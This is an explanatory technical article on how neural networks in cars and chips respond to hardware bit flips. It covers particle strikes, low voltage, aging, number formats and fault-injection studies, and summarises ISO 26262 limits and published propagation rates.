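# Bit Flips and Trust: How Far AI in Cars and Electronics Tolerates Hardware Faults

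## Bit flips, caches and the networks that run in cars

A computer chip stores every number as a row of binary digits, or bits. Occasionally a bit changes from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, without any instruction to do so, which engineers call a bit flip. In ordinary software, one flip in the wrong place can crash the program or make it produce nonsense. Neural networks tolerate bit flips better. A network that finds pedestrians and lane markings in a car's camera images adds up thousands of small contributions to reach each result, so an error in one of them often has no noticeable effect. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) collected estimates for about a dozen image networks. The chance that a temporary hardware fault changed the output ranged from roughly 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 60.

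Li and colleagues are wary of trusting a car's neural network just because it usually gives the right answer despite a flipped bit. They write that engineers had more or less taken this tolerance for granted until experiments showed that a single fault can be enough to cause a safety violation. They give the example of a faulty network that classifies a truck as a bird. Knowing how a network usually responds to a flip also leaves open how often bits flip, where in the computer they flip, and how long the wrong value stays there.

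### Particles, low voltage and wear

Most bit flips that leave the chip unharmed come from particles. Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and set off showers of secondary particles, including neutrons, some of which reach the ground. A neutron has no charge, so it cannot disturb a transistor directly. But when it strikes an atomic nucleus in the chip, it releases charged fragments that knock electrons loose along their path. A memory cell that collects enough of this charge changes state. Slow neutrons can also flip bits, because certain boron atoms absorb them and emit charged particles. Alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging can flip bits too.

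*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective servers at Google, classes such events as transient faults, more commonly called soft errors, because no physical flaw in the hardware causes them. The cell still works, and the next value the program writes there will be stored correctly.

The rate of such events is usually measured in FIT, short for failures in time. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years, and the rates of separate parts can be added together. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* covers several generations of the company's programmable chips, and in one type of on-chip memory the rate fell from 692 FIT per megabit in the 65-nanometre generation to 15 in the 7-nanometre generation. The decline is typical, although these are not car processors. Chatterjee (2020) explains in *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* that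 a smaller cell needs less charge to flip, but is also a smaller target and collects less of the charge that a particle leaves behind. On balance, errors per bit have fallen, but manufacturers have used the space to fit in more bits, so the rate for a whole chip has stayed roughly constant.

Xiong, Feeley and colleagues, in *Soft Error Characterization of D-FFs at the 5-nm Bulk FinFET Technology*, tested flip-flops, which each store one bit in a processor's logic, and found about twice the soft error rate in the newer 5-nanometre generation as in the 7-nanometre one. A car maker therefore cannot assume that a newer chip is safer.

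Low voltage corrupts bits in a different pattern. Power consumption falls with the square of the supply voltage, so designers of accelerators, the chips that run neural networks quickly, have a strong reason to lower it. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of wrong bits in on-chip memory rises exponentially as the voltage drops below a certain minimum. Small manufacturing differences make some cells weaker than others, and a cell that fails at one voltage will generally fail at any lower one. *BERRY* (2023), a paper on low-voltage autonomous machines, notes that the same cells give wrong bits through repeated reads and writes, so repeating the calculation does not help. These errors behave like a defect while the voltage stays low, but they leave no damage and disappear when it is raised.

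Transistors also wear out. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the main mechanism, bias temperature instability. The electric field inside a working transistor gradually creates tiny defects, which make the transistor switch more slowly. Eventually a signal arrives too late for its clock tick, and the circuit stores a wrong bit. Designers leave a timing margin to delay this, but heat, high voltage and constant use shrink the margin faster, which is a problem for a computer that has to last as long as the car.

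Wear of this kind is one source of permanent faults, the defects that stay in the hardware. Manufacturing flaws are another, and operators of large data centres find that these silently corrupt results in roughly one chip per thousand, according to Vavelidou and colleagues. Even when a fault is permanent, the same instruction with the same inputs can fail at one moment and work the next, depending on what else the processor has been doing. Of the 100 defective servers that the team's tests caught, only one failed reproducibly when the test was a single instruction. A brief self-test when the driver starts the car could easily miss a defect that causes errors only some of the time.

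### One camera frame on its way to the brakes

One example is a chip that Tesla put into its cars in 2019, which its designers, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, presented at that year's Hot Chips conference. The car's computer has two of the chips for redundancy, and its power supplies are also redundant. Each chip has twelve general-purpose processor cores, a graphics processor and two neural-network accelerators. The computer receives camera images and readings from radar, ultrasonic sensors, the wheels and the steering, and sends commands to the control units that operate the actuators.

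A frame starts in main memory, which is large and comparatively slow. The accelerator then copies it into its own 32 megabytes of SRAM, a faster type of memory. WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* calls this memory a cache, the general word for a small on-chip store that holds copies of data the processor will need soon. Some engineers would call it a buffer or scratchpad, because here the program largely controls what goes in. Once the data is there, the accelerator doesn't need main memory again for that run.

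The network also needs its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how strongly each input counts towards each result. A network consists of layers, which all work in much the same way. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called activations, become the next layer's inputs. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to wheels or legs. The network computes new activations for every frame but reuses the same weights.

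Tesla's accelerator does this arithmetic in a grid of 96 by 96 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit whole numbers and adds the product to a running total. According to WikiChip Fuse, the chip sends a row of input values and a column of weights across the entire grid on every tick of a two-gigahertz clock. Using each value read from memory in many multiplications saves energy, but it also means that one wrong byte can enter 96 multiplications in a single tick. The chip then writes the finished activations back to the SRAM for use in the next layer.

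After the last layer, the computer has a set of candidate objects, each with a position and a confidence score. Ordinary software on the processor cores then tracks the objects from frame to frame, plans a path and calculates how hard to brake or how far to turn the wheel.

Newer car computers have the same basic design, with more of each component. NVIDIA lists a graphics processor, Arm processor cores, 64 gigabytes of main memory and a separate safety microcontroller for its DRIVE AGX Thor. RidgeRun's *SoM Overview to NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor* gives cache sizes for a related module with the same type of Arm core, and the caches for its fourteen cores total nearly 32 megabytes. These caches hold program instructions, addresses and the planner's variables. The averaging inside a neural network does not offset a bit flip there, so a good part of the computer would be exposed even if the network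 tolerated every flip.

### What becomes of a flipped bit in a cache

When a neutron flips a bit in a cache, the effect depends mostly on how the program uses that location afterwards, and often there is no effect. The flip does no harm if the program never reads the bit again. The program may have finished with the data, or may never have needed it, since a cache fetches memory in blocks, called lines, of typically 64 bytes. The program may also write a new value over the flipped bit before reading it, which removes the error.

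Caches are small and constantly have to make room for new data. A line that the program has read but not changed is "clean", and the cache can discard it because main memory still has the original. Any bit flip in a clean line disappears when the line is discarded, and the next fetch brings back a good copy.

A bit flip in a cache starts to affect the program when the processor reads the flipped value. Each further read carries the error into another calculation, unless the program overwrites the value or the cache drops it first. The longer a value stays in the cache before its last use, the more time a particle has to flip a bit that will still be read.

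The worst case for the memory system is a bit flip in a cache line that the program has modified. The cache holds the only up-to-date version of such a "dirty" line and must eventually write it back to main memory. It usually writes back the whole line, including bytes that the program never touched, along with any flipped bit. The wrong value replaces the right one in main memory and remains there after the cache line is gone. If main memory adds check bits to the data it receives, it computes them from the corrupted data, so later checks will not detect the error.

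Hardware designers have long treated the two kinds of cache line differently. *TS Cache* (2019) describes a design that keeps clean data in ordinary cells, since another copy exists further down the memory hierarchy, and puts dirty data only in larger, sturdier cells. *Meeting the Embedded Design Needs of Automotive Applications* (Lyons, 2007) presents an Arm processor for cars in which an error in a line of instructions makes the cache discard the line and load it again. An error in a line of data raises an exception that stops the program, and software has to restore the contents.

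The share of bit flips that have no effect depends on the memory and the program. AMD estimates that in a typical design only one in twenty upsets in its chips' configuration memory causes a malfunction, mainly because most of the wiring those bits control is not in use. That figure does not apply to a car's cache, which may be far busier, but flips there are also unlikely to cause a malfunction if most of the cache holds data that the program will not use again.

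### One bad frame or thousands

The effect of a bit flip in a neural network depends greatly on whether the bit belongs to an activation or a weight. One layer writes an activation, the next layer reads it, and other data soon replaces it. If a flipped activation changes the result, it usually spoils one frame. At 30 frames a second, the next image arrives about 33 milliseconds later, and software that tracks objects over time can often compensate for the bad frame. However, some networks carry information over from earlier frames, and in those a wrong activation can linger.

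Weights stay in memory, while activations and inputs occupy the same memory only temporarily, though Stutz and colleagues point out that bit errors can strike them there too. The computer uses a flipped weight on every frame until it loads a clean copy, and an hour's driving at 30 frames a second comes to 108,000 frames. If only the cached weight is wrong, fetching it again from main memory repairs it. If the version in main memory is wrong, every fetch brings the error back, and the computer has to reload the weight from permanent storage.

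The figures at the start give the chance that a passing fault changes the output for a single frame, but a fault that persists can affect many frames. A corrupted weight that makes no difference on an empty road may still matter when a cyclist appears at dusk. Suppose it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoiling any given frame, independently of the others. The chance of at least one spoiled frame would then reach 63% after 1,000 frames, or about half a minute. The real number would differ because successive frames look alike, but a small probability per frame is much less reassuring when the fault persists.

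Flipped weights can also accumulate. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) models the damage as the flip rate multiplied by the time since the last repair. For low Earth orbit, with one flip per million bits per day, it gives illustrative times of 1.7 and 6.0 years for a network's error to grow by 5%. Particles are much scarcer on the road, and flips can't build up for years in a car that reloads its weights at every start. The greater worry in a car is a single flip in an important weight early in a long drive.

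Permanent faults do not fit this division. A memory cell stuck at 0 can corrupt any value stored in it, so it may damage activations in frame after frame, and reloading a weight into it does not correct the error.

### Naming the outcomes and setting a limit

Engineers call a fault masked if it disappears before it changes the result that matters. The simplest example from Vavelidou and colleagues is a wrong number that the program then multiplies by zero. A silent data corruption, or SDC, is a wrong output with no error signal. A detected error is one the system notices, through a crash, a hang or an alarm, but cannot correct. Detected errors are generally better than silent ones, but they are not harmless. If a car's vision computer needs one second to restart, the car travels 33 metres in that time at 120 kilometres an hour.

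Many silent corruptions are trivial. The box around a pedestrian may shift by a pixel, or a confidence score may drop from 0.97 to 0.96. A silent corruption is critical if it changes the decision, for instance by removing the pedestrian from the list of objects. Results depend heavily on where researchers draw this line. Li and colleagues mostly count a silent corruption whenever the network's top-ranked label differs from the one in a fault-free run, so confusing two breeds of dog counts the same as mistaking a truck for a bird.

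Car makers work to limits on such failures. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, rates hazards by how badly they could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could keep control. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. For ASIL D, Li and colleagues put the limit for soft errors at under 10 FIT for the entire chip that runs the network, and the accelerator can account for only part of that.

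The most common protection for memory is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with each word of data so that the hardware can detect and correct some flips. The usual form, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. It handles isolated particle strikes better than the errors caused by very low voltage. Stutz and colleagues calculate that if 1% of bits were wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more errors, which SECDED cannot correct.

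A rough estimate puts the raw flip rate far above the limit. One Tesla accelerator has 32 megabytes of memory, or 256 megabits. AMD measured 15 FIT per megabit in its 16-nanometre chips, which are close in generation to Tesla's 14-nanometre one. If that rate applied, the accelerator's memory would suffer 3,840 FIT before any protection, or one flip in about 30 years of continuous running. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have about four flips a day in this memory. The raw rate is nearly 400 times the 10 FIT allowed for the whole chip, so masking, ECC and any other safeguards have to bring the failure rate down to that limit.

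## What theory predicts when a bit flips

The harm from a bit flip depends first on the number format. A chip can store a weight of 0.5 as a whole number or in one of several floating-point formats. Depending on the format and the bit, one flip may change the weight by less than a ten-millionth or turn it into a number 39 digits long.

### One weight in four formats

The simplest format is the 8-bit integer (INT8), which Tesla's accelerator uses. Its lower seven bits have the place values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit counts as −128, so it acts as the sign. An integer cannot hold 0.5, so the network stores each weight as a whole number of steps and stores the step size separately. With steps of 1/128, a weight of 0.5 becomes 64 steps, or 01000000 in binary. If the lowest bit flips, the weight becomes 65 steps. Flipping the sign bit causes the largest change, lowering the weight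 by 128 steps to −64, or −0.5.

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, but in powers of two. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent, and the rest hold the fraction, the digits after the point. FP32, the 32-bit format, has eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and a stored number's value is 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127). For 0.5, the stored exponent is 126 and the fraction is zero. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. BF16, also 16 bits long, keeps FP32's eight exponent bits but has only seven fraction bits.

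Flipping the lowest fraction bit of an FP32 weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises the stored exponent from 126 to 254, and the weight becomes 2^127. In FP16, the top exponent bit is worth 16, so the same flip changes the weight from 0.5 to 2^15.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | 0.5 after the lowest bit flips | 0.5 after the most harmful flip |
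|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, steps of 1/128 | none | none | 0.5078 | −0.5 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.5005 | 32,768 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.5039 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.50000006 | 1.7 × 10^38 |

Most flips in a floating-point weight are mild. Of the 32 bits that encode 0.5 in FP32, 31 change it by 1.0 or less when flipped, and half change it by less than 0.002. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) work out the general rule in *RangeGuard*. A flipped fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size, and a flipped sign bit by exactly twice its size. A flipped exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, up to 2^128 for the top bit of FP32 or BF16.

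The direction of the flip also matters. When an exponent bit flips from 1 to 0, the number shrinks towards zero, so the error can't exceed the number itself. A flip from 0 to 1 is more harmful because it makes the number larger. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all weights, so flipping it almost always makes the weight larger. If the weight is between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or "not a number", a special code that spreads to every sum it enters.

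This is why bit flips in floating-point numbers cause rare but enormous errors. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports that attacks on real hardware with electromagnetic pulses pushed FP32 weights that normally lie between −1 and 1 beyond 10^30, while INT8 weights stayed within the limits of their format. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found that language models recovered best from flips when they used integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 in half the space, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit one.

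### The expected error with integer weights

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive a formula for the average damage. They consider one neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products, and let every bit of every weight flip by chance:

E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × Σxᵢ² + p² × (Σxᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

Here y is the correct total, y′ is the total after any flips, and E[…] is the average over all random outcomes. The inputs are x₁, x₂ and so on, the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, and Σ is the sum over all the inputs. Each weight is an integer of B bits, and each bit flips independently with probability p. Squaring the error keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling.

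The derivation starts with a single bit of place value V, which moves the weight up or down by V when it flips. If the bit flips with probability p, the variance of the change in the weight (its average squared distance from its mean) is p(1 − p)V². The bits flip independently, so their variances add. For B bits, the squared place values 1, 4, 16 and so on sum to (4ᴮ − 1)/3. The neuron multiplies each weight by its input, which multiplies the variance by the square of that input. Summing over all the weights gives the first term.

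The second term arises because the errors don't average out to zero. A flip can only turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, so on average flips shift a weight w by −p(1 + 2w), which pulls large positive weights down and large negative ones up. Multiplying these shifts by the inputs, adding them and squaring the sum gives the second term. It contains p², so it hardly matters when flips are rare.

Flipping one bit of an 8-bit number can change it in eight ways, and the squares of those changes add up to (4⁸ − 1)/3 = 21,845. The sign bit contributes 16,384 of that, or three-quarters. Dividing the sum by eight gives a mean square of about 2,731 for one random flip, so the root-mean-square change is about 52 steps. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives the root-mean-square change as R/√6 for an 8-bit number that covers the range from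 −R to R, which is also about 52 steps when R is 128 steps.

The formula predicts about the same error for 8-bit and 16-bit integers that cover the same range. The factor 4ᴮ is far larger for 16 bits, but the formula measures errors in steps, and the steps of a 16-bit integer are 256 times smaller. In real values, the sum of the squared changes is close to 4R²/3 for both lengths. Halving the range halves the error. In simulations of two image networks, Huang, Xue and colleagues found about the same relative error for both lengths at the same flip rate. Bacellar and colleagues count low precision among the features that make a network tolerant, and it did help in their tests, but something other than this term must have contributed. According to the formula, a narrow range and the absence of an exponent reduce the error.

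For floating-point weights, the same approach gives an average of little use. If an FP32 weight is 0.5 and each bit has a one in a million billion chance of flipping, the weight will almost certainly stay intact, yet the expected squared error is about 3 × 10^61, nearly all of it from one bit. Bacellar and colleagues also have to exclude infinity and "not a number" from the calculation, so the average omits some of the worst outcomes.

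### How a network hides an error

A wrong activation does little harm if the next layer multiplies it by a weight near zero, and trained networks have many such weights. A wrong weight does no harm while its input is zero, because their product is zero. But small integer weights are no safer than large ones from flips in their own bits. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 quantization steps, whether its value was 100 steps or 1.

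One error matters less when a neuron adds up many products. Suppose it adds up 256, every input is 1, and the weights are typically 30 steps in size, as often negative as positive. The products largely cancel, so a typical total is 30 × √256, or 480 steps. An average flip of 52 steps changes that total by 11%. With 2,304 products, a typical total is 1,440 steps, and the same flip changes it by less than 4%.

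However, a bigger layer also has more bits that can flip. At a rate of one flip per 100,000 bits, Bacellar and colleagues found that a network for handwritten digits with 1,024 neurons in its hidden layer lost nearly 40% in accuracy, while one with 64 neurons stayed accurate. They attribute this to the second term of the formula, which grows with the square of the number of inputs. A simpler explanation is that the larger network had more weights with a flipped top exponent bit. The networks used FP32, and at this rate about eight of the larger network's roughly 813,000 weights would have had that bit flipped, compared with an expected 0.5 in the smaller network.

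The network then applies an activation function to the sum. The most common one in image networks is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the correct total is −50 and a flip raises it to −10, ReLU returns zero either way. If the correct total is 20 and a flip turns it into minus one trillion, ReLU returns zero, so the output is off by only 20. But if the flip turns it into plus one trillion, ReLU passes that value on unchanged.

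Pooling has a similar bias. In its usual form, it keeps only the largest of a few neighbouring activations, so it tends to discard values that are wrongly low and pass on values that are wrongly high.

Normalisation, which rescales values to a standard average and spread, can shrink an extreme value until it looks ordinary, but most of the information in the other values is lost. If one of 1,024 values becomes astronomically large, layer normalisation, the form common in language models, reduces it to about 32 and squeezes the other 1,023 to almost exactly −0.03.

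That may be why researchers judge these mechanisms differently. Huang, Di and Li say that activation functions and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, correct faults in the early and middle layers of language models. Ko and colleagues warn that residual connections and normalisation can preserve one corrupted activation across many layers. The first view probably describes moderate errors better, and the second extreme ones.

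Bounded activation functions limit errors in both directions. A sigmoid always returns a value between 0 and 1. A step function returns only 0 or 1, so an error changes the output only if it pushes the total across the threshold. *MCEL* (2026) describes this for networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. One flipped weight changes a neuron's count by 1, so if the count is 10 above the threshold, any nine flips leave the output unchanged.

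Huang, Xue and colleagues calculate that an error stays about the same size relative to the activations around it as it passes through more layers, and their simulations showed only small variations. Bacellar and colleagues found deeper networks less tolerant of bit flips, but the team flipped bits in all layers at the same rate, so each extra layer added errors of its own.

A network that sorts images into categories has one more protection. It scores each category and picks the highest, so an error changes the answer only if it gives a different category the top score. Huang, Xue and colleagues treat the errors in the scores as bell-shaped noise. Suppose there are two categories and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. If the correct category leads by 2.8, the network still picks it 98% of the time. If it leads by 0.5, the network picks it only 64% of the time. Adding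 categories makes a mistake more likely, because any wrong category could end up with the highest score. With 999 wrong categories, all 2.8 behind, the network picks the right one only about one time in three.

### Distances and steering angles

A car often needs its neural network to estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead or the steering angle, rather than choose a category. Such a network lacks a classifier's final choice between categories, which can keep a small error from changing the output. *TensorFI* (2020), which presents a software tool for deliberately introducing faults, includes a steering model from comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance software. A single flip produced a wrong output more often in this model than in the image classifiers. This result depends on how large a deviation counts as wrong, and the thresholds ranged from 15 to 120 degrees.

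In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out that the last layers of the network in openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, calculate distances and speeds as plain weighted sums, which cannot mask errors from earlier layers.

Small errors in such outputs are usually harmless. For example, a steering angle that is off by a tenth of a degree makes no practical difference. But the error grows in proportion to the change in a final-layer weight. If changing the weight by one step shifts the estimated distance by 10 centimetres, flipping its sign bit shifts it by 12.8 metres. A pedestrian detector has both kinds of output. Software compares its confidence score with a threshold, which can hide an error, but uses the box coordinates directly.

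### Networks made of lookup tables

Bacellar and colleagues take the idea of bounded errors to its extreme with networks that have no weights. Each neuron receives a few binary inputs and looks up its binary output in a small stored table. With six inputs, the table has 64 entries, so a flip in one entry changes the neuron's output for only one of the 64 input combinations.

The experiments tested lookup-table networks on four small tasks: recognising handwritten digits, clothing and spoken keywords, and detecting unusual machine sounds. Each flip rate was tested in about 100 trials with random flips. Networks with FP32 or FP16 weights collapsed at around one wrong bit in 100,000. At one wrong bit in 1,000, they lost about 62% in accuracy on average, while the lookup-table networks lost almost nothing. The lookup-table networks lost 2% when a tenth of their bits were wrong and 8% when a fifth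 were. They fell to guessing only when half their bits were wrong, because the contents of the tables are then random.

Particles flip bits at far lower rates than these. In the 256 megabits of memory in Tesla's accelerator, one wrong bit in 100,000 would mean nearly 2,700 flips at once, whereas the rough estimate for particle strikes was one flip in 30 years. The tests are more relevant to chips that run at very low voltage. The tasks are also much simpler than driving, and Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown lookup tables alone can replace large image networks.

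### When flips are not independent

The formula assumes that bits flip independently, which Bacellar and colleagues call a first-order abstraction. But one particle can upset several neighbouring memory cells. *Evaluation of Multi-Cell Upsets at the 5-nm Bulk FinFET Technology Node* reports that alpha particles did so in on-chip memory at normal voltage. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* assumes in its simulations that about a third of strikes flip more than one bit.

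Within a single 8-bit integer, flipping several bits instead of one makes little difference. Even if all eight bits flip, the weight moves by at most 255 steps, about twice as far as the worst single flip moves it. In floating-point formats, *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) found that when flips in two or three adjacent bits did damage, the effect was much like flipping only the highest of those bits.

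Whether bit flips are independent matters greatly in memory protected by SECDED, where only multiple flips in the same word get past the correction. Suppose each bit has a one in a billion chance of being wrong. If flips are independent, the chance that a 64-bit word contains two wrong bits is about 2 in a million billion. If just 1% of strikes flipped two bits in the same word, that chance would be about 300,000 times higher. Designers can reduce the risk by spacing the bits of each word apart on the chip.

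Faults in shared hardware violate the assumption more seriously. Ko and colleagues describe a driver circuit in the stacked memory of data-centre chips that can corrupt 32 bits in one access if it fails. A defect in an arithmetic unit can distort many products in the same direction. If it adds 64 to each of 1,000 products, their total is wrong by 64,000. Independent errors of the same size, each equally likely to be positive or negative, would mostly cancel and typically leave an error of about 2,000.

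Faults in shared hardware also weaken the case for integers. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) simulated an accelerator and found that the most vulnerable parts were the 32-bit registers in the arithmetic array and the accumulator, which holds running totals. A flip in the top bit of a 32-bit total changes it by about two billion, while the product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384.

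The step size is another weak point, because all the weights in a layer usually share it and the chip may store it as a floating-point number. A flip in its exponent rescales the entire layer. Bacellar and colleagues show that such a flip is improbable. In a layer with 100,000 8-bit weights, a 32-bit step size and an 8-bit shared offset take up 40 of 800,040 bits, so only about one random flip in 20,000 hits either of them.

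### A small average can hide a large error

If the earlier neuron with 256 inputs of 1 has 8-bit weights, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping, the expected squared error is 5.6, which gives a root-mean-square error of 2.4 steps. But 99.8% of the time no bit flips and the error is zero. When a bit does flip, the root-mean-square error is 52 steps. The expected squared error limits how often large errors occur, so the probability of an error of 100 steps or more cannot exceed 5.6/100², or about 0.06%. It doesn't limit how large an error can be, and for floating-point weights it is too large to usefully limit how often large errors occur either.

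Errors with the same variance can also differ greatly in the harm they do. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* compares bit flips with bell-shaped noise of equal variance and finds the flips worse by 28 to 40 decibels, a factor of roughly 600 to 10,000 in power.

An average over all weights also hides the few that matter most. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped sign bits in 48 image networks. In many of them, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. But two deliberately chosen flips in the widely used ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy by 99.8%. The most harmful targets were large weights in the early layers, where one wrong sign can ruin an edge detector that all later layers depend on. A second flip in the same filter can partly cancel the first, so the number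 of flips is a poor guide to the damage. Flipping the sign of a floating-point weight leaves its size unchanged, so a network can fail without any weight taking an extreme value.

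## Fault injection in software: which bits and layers matter

Researchers find out which bit flips change a network's answer by causing them on purpose, a method called fault injection. The cheapest way is in software. A program first runs the network on an input without any fault and saves the output. It then runs the same input again, but flips one bit of one number, such as a weight or an activation in the third layer, at a chosen moment in the calculation. Comparing the two outputs shows whether the network masked the fault or the flip silently corrupted the result. The researchers repeat this thousands of times, varying the number, the bit and the moment. The share of flips that change the output is the propagation probability.

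### Three thousand flips without a failure

Networks have too many bits to test one by one. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues counted the bits in two driving systems' convolution layers, which slide small grids of weights across an image. The team found about 186 million bits in openpilot and 2.4 billion in Baidu's Apollo, and estimated that testing every possible fault would take thousands of years. Researchers therefore test a random sample of faults.

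A sample can easily miss rare failures. Suppose 3,000 random injections produce no wrong output. If each injection had probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.1%. The experiment therefore gives 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%, but it can't show that p is zero. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 injections with no wrong output.

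A rate of 0.1% is not especially low for a car. The rough estimate for bit flips in the memory of one Tesla accelerator was 3,840 FIT before any protection. If 0.1% of those flips changed the output, the failure rate would be 3.8 FIT, more than a third of the limit for the whole chip.

Random sampling is even worse at finding a handful of dangerous bits. If 100 of openpilot's 186 million bits could each cause a failure, 3,000 random flips would have about a 1 in 600 chance of hitting any of them. Zhao and colleagues also point out that most randomly timed injections miss the moments in a drive when an error would be dangerous.

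Larger errors tend to do more harm, which makes a more efficient search possible. If flipping one bit of a number changes the answer, flipping a higher bit usually will too, so a program can find the lowest harmful bit without testing every bit. In their 2025 review, Li and colleagues report that such a search found 99.6% of the safety-critical bits in their tests, with much less computation than random injection.

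### Four image networks and six number formats

Much of this research goes back to *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017), which tested four image classifiers. ConvNet has five layers and sorts images into ten categories, while AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN have eight to twelve layers and sort images into 1,000. The team modified a neural-network simulator so that each line of its code corresponded to a part of an accelerator. They then injected 3,000 random bit flips into each part, one per run.

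They repeated the tests in three floating-point formats (16, 32 and 64 bits) and three fixed-point formats. A fixed-point number is an integer with the binary point in a set place, so some bits represent the whole part and the rest represent the fraction. In the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer, especially flips from 0 to 1. In the fixed-point formats, only flips in the whole-part bits mattered.

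A format's range mattered more than its number of bits. Of two 32-bit fixed-point formats, one uses 21 bits for the whole-number part and can hold values up to about two million, while the other uses five and holds values only up to 32. In AlexNet, a flip changed the top category 7.19% of the time in the wide format, about 240 times as often as in the narrow one. The 2025 review gives the ratio as 260 and describes both formats as floating-point, but the original paper lists them as fixed-point. The exact ratio is uncertain because the rate in the narrow format was only about 0.03%.

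A format with a narrow range that stops at 32 has to clip AlexNet's first-layer activations, which normally reach about 660. The team compared each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same network, so the results do not measure how much the clipping itself would reduce accuracy.

Most harmful errors were large. In AlexNet with FP16, 80% of the wrong values that changed the answer were outside the range seen in fault-free runs, compared with under 10% of those that didn't. Li and colleagues therefore proposed detectors for out-of-range values, along with sturdier circuits for the most sensitive bits.

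The effect of a flip also depended on the layer. Flips in the first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet rarely changed the answer, because both networks normalise the values after each of those layers. Flips in their last three layers were more harmful, because each activation there affects every activation in the next layer and few layers remain to mask the error. NiN has neither the normalisation nor final layers connected in this way, and its layers were about equally vulnerable.

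The team also modelled the memories of Eyeriss, a research accelerator with a published design. Flips in these memories generally did more harm than flips in the arithmetic units, partly because the accelerator reads a stored value several times. The table gives the share of flips that changed the top category with a 16-bit fixed-point format.

| Network | Shared buffer, which holds activations between layers | Local memory for weights |
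|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 69.70% | 66.37% |
| AlexNet | 0.16% | 3.17% |
| CaffeNet | 0.07% | 2.87% |
| NiN | 0.03% | 4.13% |

In the three larger networks, flips in the weight memory were at least 20 times as likely to change the answer as flips in the shared buffer. The exact ratio is uncertain because NiN's 0.03% represents one failure in 3,000 injections.

ConvNet hardly tolerated bit flips. Li and colleagues attribute this to its few layers and lack of normalisation. Its small activations probably contributed too. In the first three layers they stay between about −2.2 and 1.7, so flipping the format's highest integer bit, which changes a value by 16, causes an error much larger than the activations themselves.

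The 2025 review credits this work with overturning the belief in broad immunity. It also collects estimates from later experiments, most of which appear below.

| Network | Number format | Target of the injections | Propagation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | FP32 / FP16 | Registers and memory | 1.62% / 0.28% |
| AlexNet | FP32 / FP16 | Registers and memory | 0.38% / 0.32% |
| Six image classifiers | INT8 | Activations | 0.15% to 0.8% |
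| VGG16, image classifier | 32-bit fixed-point | Activations | 1.04% |
| VGG11, traffic signs | 32-bit fixed-point | Activations | 0.1% |
| Two driving networks | 32-bit fixed-point | Activations | 0.12% and 0.092% |

The experiments differed in where they injected faults and in the number format, so the table is a poor basis for ranking networks. It does show why the review recommends protecting image networks even though it calls them "naturally highly resilient". If 1.62% of faults caused wrong outputs, the 3,840 FIT estimated for Tesla's accelerator memory would lead to 62 FIT of wrong outputs, six times the limit for the whole chip.

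### One bit position at a time

Engineers at AMD used a much harsher test in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, a paper accepted at the 2026 MICRO conference on computer hardware. They flipped one bit position in every targeted value at once, then did the same for the next position. A network that still works when a particular bit is wrong in every value should normally cope when that bit is wrong in only one.

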